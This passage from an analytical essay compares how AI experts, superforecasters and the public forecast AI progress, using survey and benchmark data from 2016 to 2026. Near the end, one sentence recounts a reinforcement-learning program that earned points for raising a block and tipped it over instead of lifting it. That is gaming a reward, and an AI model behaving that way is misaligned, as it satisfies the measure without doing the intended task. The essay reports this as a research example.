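The gap was consistent but modest. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Careless answers from the public don't seem to explain the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress.

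On drug discovery, the public expected more than the experts in the short run and less in the long run. The public's median forecast rises sixfold between 2027 and 2040, while the experts' rises nearly sixteenfold. We would see this pattern if distance from AI led people to overrate how good it is now and underrate how fast it is improving. But this is only one question, and few people outside the pharmaceutical industry would have any idea of the current share.

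These results count against both claims, which imply that the public should expect more progress than experts do. Working closely with models could still bias experts toward low forecasts. Experts also follow the research, know the recent trends and may have joined the field because they expected a lot from it, and any of these could raise their forecasts by more than seeing models fail every day lowers them.

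### Predicting what experts will say

One LEAP result fits the claim that outsiders are too easily impressed. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The public gave this scenario a 26% chance on average, and the experts 23%.

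These figures are estimates of the percentage of LEAP panellists who would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. The first version of the paper wrongly described them as the chance of rapid progress. The public's 26% is therefore partly a guess about experts' future opinions. Someone who was sure progress would be moderate but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would answer 25%.

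Specialists can misjudge their colleagues' opinions. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, but the researchers had guessed on average that 47% would, perhaps because the people who believed in scaling were the loudest. An outsider who learned about the field from the same people would probably have made the same mistake.

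For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed similar groups from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for the probability that each of three such scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. The table shows each group's average answers.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 52 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
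| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 401 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The public again gave the rapid scenario the most weight, but it also gave the slow scenario more weight than the economists or the AI staff did. This could reflect uncertainty, since a person with no idea what will happen might give each scenario a third, which would raise the share of whichever scenario everyone else thinks least likely. If we count slow progress as 0, moderate as 1 and rapid as 2, the AI staff average 0.78, the public 0.77, the economists 0.75 and the superforecasters 0.68. The scale is arbitrary, but on it the AI staff and the public expect almost the same pace of progress.

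Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group than between groups. The middle half of the AI staff gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%. The study's samples may also be unusual, since only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

The median economist in their study gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance, while the median economist in a February 2026 LEAP survey gave it 20%. That gap is larger than the gap between economists and AI staff in either study, which shows how much the choice of respondents can matter.

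### Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy staff

LEAP's experts differ in how closely they work with AI, so Murphy and colleagues compared the four professions with each other on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 pairwise comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20 if the professions had the same views. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on the popular beliefs that economists are sceptical about AI progress and that AI company employees are unusually optimistic.

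They also cautioned that smaller groups make real differences harder to detect. By a rough calculation with the usual formula for their test, a single comparison with about 70 people in each group would detect a gap as large as the average one between experts and the public only a little more than a third of the time. A single comparison that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

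If industry staff had differed by that much from each of the other professions on every forecast, about 85 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant. A large, general difference between the professions is therefore unlikely, but the comparisons could have missed a smaller difference or one limited to a few questions.

But profession is a poor measure of how closely someone works with AI. An economist who programs with AI all day sees more failures than a computer scientist who works on theory, and the policy group includes staff of Epoch AI, which tracks the abilities of new models. People at leading AI laboratories were also under-represented, making up 18% of the experts Murphy and colleagues originally set out to invite but only 8% of those who took part. The tests didn't correct for this. The heads of those laboratories publicly predict much faster progress than the median LEAP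 expert does.

In the LEAP survey from February 2026, computer scientists expected less progress than some other experts. Their median figure for the rapid scenario was 15%, compared with 20% for economists and 23% for AI industry and policy staff. This would fit the idea that academics, who often work with smaller or older models, are less impressed than people who use the newest ones. But the answers overlapped heavily, with the middle half of computer scientists giving between 10% and 25% and the middle half of industry and policy staff between 12% and 30%.

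The experts disagreed widely about much else. A quarter of them thought there was at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. These are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people have solved one.

In their written explanations, experts made arguments on both sides of this debate. One who expected slow change wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another, who expected a very large impact, wrote that people "fundamentally don't think in exponentials". If daily work with AI pushed most people towards one of these views, the professions would probably have differed more.

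### When outsiders expected more

An older survey found the pattern both claims predict. Walsh (2018), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked specialists in AI and robotics, and a group of non-specialists, when computers would reach human-level performance across a wide range of skills. The specialists typically gave dates decades later than the non-specialists did. They also expected fewer occupations to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. Walsh suggested that public expectations about the speed of progress might need dampening.

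Walsh and LEAP may disagree partly because they surveyed different kinds of outsiders. Murphy and colleagues note that Walsh's non-specialists had a demonstrated interest in AI. People who follow AI news may well expect more from AI than researchers or the average member of the public do. The claim that distance from the work makes people expect too much of AI may therefore apply to enthusiasts and not to outsiders in general. LEAP can't test this because it weighted its public sample to resemble the whole population.

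Walsh also carried out his survey years before ChatGPT, and AI researchers have since brought their forecasts forward. The best record of this comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, its respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In 2023, the 2,778 researchers it surveyed gave the same chance by 2047.

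The wording of the question affected these answers more than seven years of progress did. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the date for occupations was about 75 years later than the date for tasks, and in 2023 it was 2116, or 69 years later, although the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers also tended to give later dates when asked how likely something was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability.

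A date from an AI Impacts survey is therefore not comparable with one from a public poll that used different wording. Even when the wording is the same, researchers who do similar work can disagree widely. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. Both groups published at the same conferences and presumably saw the same kinds of failure.

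### Surveys of opinions about AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could hold that opinion and still expect someone to find a better approach soon, so this result doesn't show that researchers expect slow progress, although people often cite it as evidence that they do. The survey also had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that researchers are more sceptical than anyone else.

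In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. The public's greater pessimism about jobs could come from a belief that AI will soon be very capable, but it could just as well come from a low opinion of employers or from the fact that the experts' own jobs are safer.

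LEAP asked nearly the same question about AI's overall effect in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. The expert figure is close to Pew's, but LEAP's public was more than twice as likely as Pew's to be positive. Opinions may have changed in a year, but LEAP's public sample may also think better of AI than most Americans do. If so, LEAP's results may understate how much less the public expects from AI than experts do.

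### How the same people's forecasts changed

Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show who changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

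| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times. The superforecasters raised their estimates most, and by 2026 they were much closer to the experts. In the first survey, the largest share of superforecasters (38%) thought a technology of the decade was the most likely outcome. By 2026 the largest share (43%) chose a technology of the century.

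About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier estimate, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The public's average hardly changed over those nine months, even though AI companies released several stronger models with plenty of publicity. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that demonstrations easily impress outsiders.

The experts' upward revision is weak evidence that they had underestimated AI progress. An unbiased forecaster should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so a long run of upward revisions would suggest a habit of underestimating. But this is a single revision, and the superforecasters, who don't work on AI for a living, made a larger one.

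### When models will manage eight-hour tasks

The eighth survey also asked about METR's stricter 80% time horizon. Panellists forecast how long the record would be by the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

The last two columns below show how quickly the horizon would have to double to match each group's median answers, assuming it reaches eight hours in the middle of the year the group named.

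| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time during 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

The groups gave similar forecasts for 2026, when they could extend the recent trend, but disagreed about how sharply it would slow afterwards. These doubling times are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions, and some panellists may have allowed for the possibility that METR would stop measuring. Even after a large correction, though, all three groups would still expect a marked slowdown. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027.

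The experts expected a slowdown, which fits Yudkowsky's critique of specialists. But closeness to the models can't be the main reason, because the public expected a far sharper slowdown. Superforecasters expected the mildest slowdown, although in 2025 they had usually agreed with the experts or expected less progress than the experts did. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had also expected less progress than a small group of experts did, and both groups' forecasts proved too low.

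So two groups that don't work on AI gave forecasts on either side of the experts'. Unlike most members of the public, the superforecasters have practice extrapolating trends and revising their estimates. That practice may affect a forecast more than distance from AI does.

In the eighth survey's longer-range question, the superforecasters expected AGI only slightly sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

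On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. That was already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and within half an hour of the other two medians.

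## Whose forecasts came closer to what happened?

Less than three weeks after LEAP's time-horizon forecasts, METR published a result that exceeded one of them. Older forecasts give a better test because the forecasters had to look further ahead. Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI progress for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

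### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best scores AI models would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. His research group had created one of them, MATH, which consists of problems from contests for strong high-school mathematicians. Computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, up to professional level.

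The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. For each question, they assigned probabilities to the possible scores. Under the payment rule, they would earn the most on average by stating what they really believed. Steinhardt then checked how far their central forecast was from the true score and whether that score fell within the range they considered plausible.

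| Benchmark | Task | Best score, August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | not given | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Labelling images altered to fool the model | not given | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

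The forecasters missed badly on the two language benchmarks, where the results fell in the far tail of their distributions. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. Their forecasts were a little too low on video and too high on images altered to fool models.

The MATH result also depended on chance timing. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in a paper released on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress on MATH. They were still wrong to treat a jump as nearly impossible, since the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

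Other forecasters did no better. Eli Lifland, who had a good record in general forecasting, published a prediction for MATH, and the result was even further outside his range than outside Hypermind's. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four. *AI Performance on MATH Dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021) put a similar question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and it resolved on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%. The site's final forecast was 95%, but users could update until the question closed, so that forecast is little evidence of their foresight.

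### What the researchers expected

Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters, who did not need to be practitioners. In 2021 he had considered the Hypermind forecasts for MATH aggressive, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

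The MATH paper warned that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger, so substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale, in a passage quoted in a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. This was partly right, since Minerva's developers trained it further on a large amount of mathematical text, and later models gained from learning to write out their reasoning in steps. But the MATH researchers don't seem to have expected anyone to find the other improvements within 18 months.

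This is the closest thing in the record to the error Yudkowsky described, but the evidence is thin because Steinhardt was relying on his impression of colleagues who hadn't written down any forecasts.

The AI Impacts surveys collected forecasts with dates from researchers. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 respondents were reasonably accurate overall, but game-playing and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming advanced faster. The mid-2022 respondents did worse. They expected models to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class or to answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

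This is direct evidence that practitioners underestimated progress, but it doesn't show that working with models was the reason. AI Impacts didn't ask outsiders about these milestones, and outsiders may have been just as surprised. The 2016 pattern is also evidence against a general pessimism among researchers, since the same people expected too much of robots and too little of language models.

### Better results two years in

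In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2023, with his reasoning. The top score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecast, although he calculated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some of their misses look worse. Lifland thought this limit might have explained the first year's miss on MMLU, but not that year's miss on MATH.

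Steinhardt then reversed his opinion and now thought that AI experts had forecast better than generalists. He suggested two reasons why his impression had been different a year earlier. Researchers who volunteer a forecast may be better at forecasting than those who don't. He had also based his first impression on hallway conversations, whereas these experts had given formal numbers with some money at stake.

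If Steinhardt's second reason is right, researchers' casual remarks underrate progress more than their considered forecasts do, which matters to anyone who asks an engineer what is coming. A hallway remark probably draws on whatever went wrong that week, while people making a formal forecast have to look up the trend. However, Steinhardt had only a few cases, and he compared different researchers in the two years.

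Some people who worked closely with AI models also had information that outsiders could not have had. One participant in both Steinhardt's contest and a larger tournament that year did not answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for many months before it became public.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up LEAP, had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, along with many shorter-range developments. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would bring the two groups to agreement.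 *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

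| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of 25% isn't a mistake in itself, since things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. But progress was faster than both groups had expected on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If we multiply the four probabilities together, the experts gave the combination of outcomes about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That overstates the difference, because one burst of progress in language models produced all four results, which makes them closer to one large surprise than to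 four independent ones.

Part of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about existing results. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt examined these forecasts and concluded that the superforecasters had missed the Minerva paper. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher from the start, and the superforecasters raised theirs after the two groups exchanged information. One superforecaster wrote that Steinhardt's contest was "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

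Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, thought many of the others suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Their outside view would have worked well for most of AI's history, but in 2022 it led careful people who kept their distance from the subject to expect too little, which is the opposite of what the claim about dazzled outsiders predicts.

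### How much of this was expertise in AI?

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily have been chance. A standard deviation here measures how much individual participants' scores typically varied. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

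The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on other subjects. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters both in AI and in these technologies. It's possible that experts in a technology tend to expect more of it, and that AI happened to be the field where this made their forecasts more accurate.

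Few of the "experts" worked with AI models, either. The tournament recruited specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate and existential risk in general. So few AI specialists answered the questions about the cost of training AI that the researchers pooled all the experts together. About two-thirds of that pool specialized in either AI or existential risk generally.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, so this difference could explain the experts' higher forecasts as well as any technical knowledge does. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* added that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed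 were unusually open to strange ideas. Some participants also complained about the superforecasters. One said the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and another reported seeing an estimate that fewer than 100 people will ever be born.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts' figure was about $60 million. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around $60 million already. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledged that the 2024 forecast was already wrong well before the year began. For 2030, both groups expected only $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted a run of over $1 billion by 2025. The experts started with much higher figures for 2030 but lowered them during the discussions,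 so talking to superforecasters seems to have made their forecasts worse on this question.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

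### A survey of enthusiasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI scored the answers. The 421 respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

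This is the closest the scored forecasts come to a sample of young practitioners, but it is a sample of those who follow AI forecasting and expect rapid change.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
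| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath jumped to 71.7% and 24%. Respondents who answered later therefore had an easier job. Even so, they did far better than the 2021 forecasters, who were also forecasting only a year ahead.

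Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

The revenue miss is harder to excuse, because the survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of it. The survey's number for OpenAI came from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew nearly fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low. The respondents expected more from AI than almost anyone, but they underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

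The respondents also underestimated one danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone cause a catastrophe, and the respondents gave only a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had argued that a model wouldn't invent a new kind of threat, which was probably right, but the rating could also rise if models gave useful help to people with basic training. Epoch AI compares this with a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated that kind of help. The biologists knew their subject well, but that doesn't mean they knew what the latest models could do with it.

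In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts for the next year than those who expected them later, but were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores were slightly lower, though the difference could have been due to chance. Epoch didn't report separate results for people with and without experience in AI, so we can't tell from the survey whether experience helped.

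### LEAP's first answers

Late in 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. The forecast for 2026 is already too low, because the question counts the highest score on any quarter's set of problems.

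A reader of that report pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. The best four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

Some of the jump in the record score may have been luck rather than a gain in ability. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would get five or more right only about 5% of the time, but the record is the best score among many models. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would get five or more right is nearly 40%. Even so, a careful forecaster would have expected records on such a small test to jump unpredictably, and would have given a higher number.

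LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon look too low as well. The May measurement that exceeded the public's figure came from an early version of one model, and The Information has since reported a 50% horizon of about a working week. The May model's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the ratio is still about the same, the 80% horizon may now be approaching eight hours, a level that all three groups' median forecasts put in 2028 or later. This is a rough guess because the ratio varies between models.

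### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of them, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. Within about a month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored roughly 25%. Epoch's own highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

The drop from "several years" to one month is less dramatic than it sounds. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of a good undergraduate, half are at graduate level and a quarter are at research level, so a model could score 25% without solving any research-level problems. The benchmark also checks only the final answer, so models could sometimes guess it using an informal argument. A mathematician thinking about how to prove a result may not allow for that.

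Some forecasters also overestimated progress on FrontierMath. The researcher who scored the AI Digest survey works at Epoch, which built the benchmark. In May 2025 he predicted that the best score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable guess. The best score was 40.7%. He blamed himself for reading too much into o3's sudden jump and the difficulty levels. The survey respondents' median forecast also rose after o3, from about 30% below the final result to about 10% above it.

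In 2026, FrontierMath scores rose faster than nearly everyone had forecast. When Epoch added a fourth, harder tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems that remained in the top tier. LEAP's median expert had expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public had expected 50%. Unless models did worse on the easier problems, they passed both forecasts more than four years early. The 2025 scores are hard to compare with the new ones because errors in the problems may have caused some of the earlier failures.

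On FrontierMath, the public's forecasts were less accurate than the experts'. A top mathematician underestimated progress, and a specialist in measuring AI overestimated it for 2025, though an equally bold forecast for 2026 would have done well.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some of the people who work most closely with AI models have overestimated AI progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Neither happened across the industry. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 16% of developers neither used AI tools nor planned to, and a month before the one-year deadline, little more than half of experienced developers used AI at work every day.

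Amodei may have been thinking of firms like his own. The engineer who compared models to a creative-writing student said in 2026 that AI now wrote all of his code. A forecaster surrounded by early adopters can describe them correctly but misjudge everyone else. Amodei also runs a company that sells the product he makes predictions about, as does Elon Musk, whose driverless taxis missed their dates, so Amodei's promise may reflect marketing more than his private estimate.

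Lifland, whose 2021 forecast for MATH had been far too low, later overestimated progress. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research within about two years. It predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the record was still only 80.9% in December. In early 2026, its writers graded their 2025 predictions and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace, though most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a development forecast to take two years would take about three.

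That error is small compared with those of forecasts that underestimated progress. LEAP's median expert expected models to need five years to reach a LiveCodeBench Pro score that they reached within weeks. But an extra year still matters a good deal to anyone planning around *AI 2027*, which described the most important change its writers could imagine.

AI progress was also slow in forecasting. In 2022 Steinhardt noted that AI systems were much worse than people at predicting events, as they had been at mathematics a year earlier, and wondered whether they would catch up as fast. They took about four years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several AI entries is no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters, though this doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

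### Who was wrong about what

The errors sort better by the kind of question than by the kind of forecaster.

| Question | Forecasts that were too low | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Language and mathematics benchmarks, 2021 to 2022 | Professional forecasters, superforecasters and, by less, domain experts | None of the groups |
| What language models could do by 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | None recorded |
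| Benchmarks in 2025 | AI Digest respondents, on Cybench and OSWorld | AI Digest respondents, on SWE-bench Verified; *AI 2027* |
| Coding and mathematics after 2025 | LEAP's experts and public | None so far |
| Robotics, games and resistance to trickery | None recorded | Machine-learning researchers; Hypermind's forecasters |
| Spread of AI through the economy | AI Digest respondents, on revenue | Heads of companies |

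On benchmarks, where the record is fullest, people with some expertise in AI usually underestimated progress, but people without it underestimated it more. If seeing failures every day were the main cause of low forecasts, the superforecasters of 2022 should have been more accurate than the experts, and they weren't. The public, who are further from the work, didn't expect too much progress either. The best evidence that working closely with AI lowers forecasts is the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, who expected to wait years for tools that were months away, but nobody asked outsiders the same questions.

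The scored record also favours people who predict fast progress, for a reason unrelated to judgement. Forecasts that are too low tend to be proved wrong first, because a forecast that something won't happen before 2030 can be proved wrong on any day until then, while a forecast that it will happen by 2030 can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. LEAP's panellists have already been wrong about 2030 in at least one case, but people who expect machines to do every task by that year can't be proved wrong for more than three years.

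## Why did prominent researchers change their views after 2022?

Scored forecasts show who was wrong but rarely why. Several well-known researchers have explained publicly why they changed their minds about AI. If seeing failures every day makes people expect too little, at least some of these researchers should say that their own failing systems misled them, as one of them very nearly did.

### Yoshua Bengio and the systems in his laboratory

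Yoshua Bengio, who runs a large academic AI group in Montreal, won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He wrote that the systems his laboratory trained were "so incompetent relative to humans that it was difficult to feel a threat".

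When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He had spent years trying to give neural networks what psychologists call system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He soon found cases where ChatGPT wrote nonsense, and he took these as a sign that it was still far from reasoning. Within a month or two, though, he saw that it had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust.

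Bengio's essay is the best testimony for the claim that working closely with AI models makes people underestimate progress. He lists the weakness of his own systems among the reasons for his old view, and he first responded to a much better system by looking for its mistakes. But his own systems came from a university laboratory, and regular use of the best model available changed his view within months. His case suggests that working closely with weak models can lead people to underestimate progress, but it is much less clear that working with the strongest ones would have had the same effect.

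He also had reasons unrelated to failures. For over two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks, which he thought might supply the missing reasoning, so his shorter estimate rested partly on hopes for his own method. He described how painful it was to think that his life's work might be dangerous. A researcher who wants his work to be harmless would like human-level AI to be far away, however well his systems perform.

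A change of mind doesn't prove that the old view was wrong. AI had already mastered language when Bengio revised his views, so he had certainly underestimated how soon that would happen. It's too early to tell whether he was also wrong about human-level AI, since his new estimate for it is 2028 to 2043.

### Alex Irpan's three forecasts

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) the failures that he and his colleagues kept running into in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a score. One of the best programs needed about 83 hours of play to reach human scores on Atari games that most people pick up in minutes. Another program, which earned points for how high it raised the bottom of a red block, learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. When people asked Irpan whether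 reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

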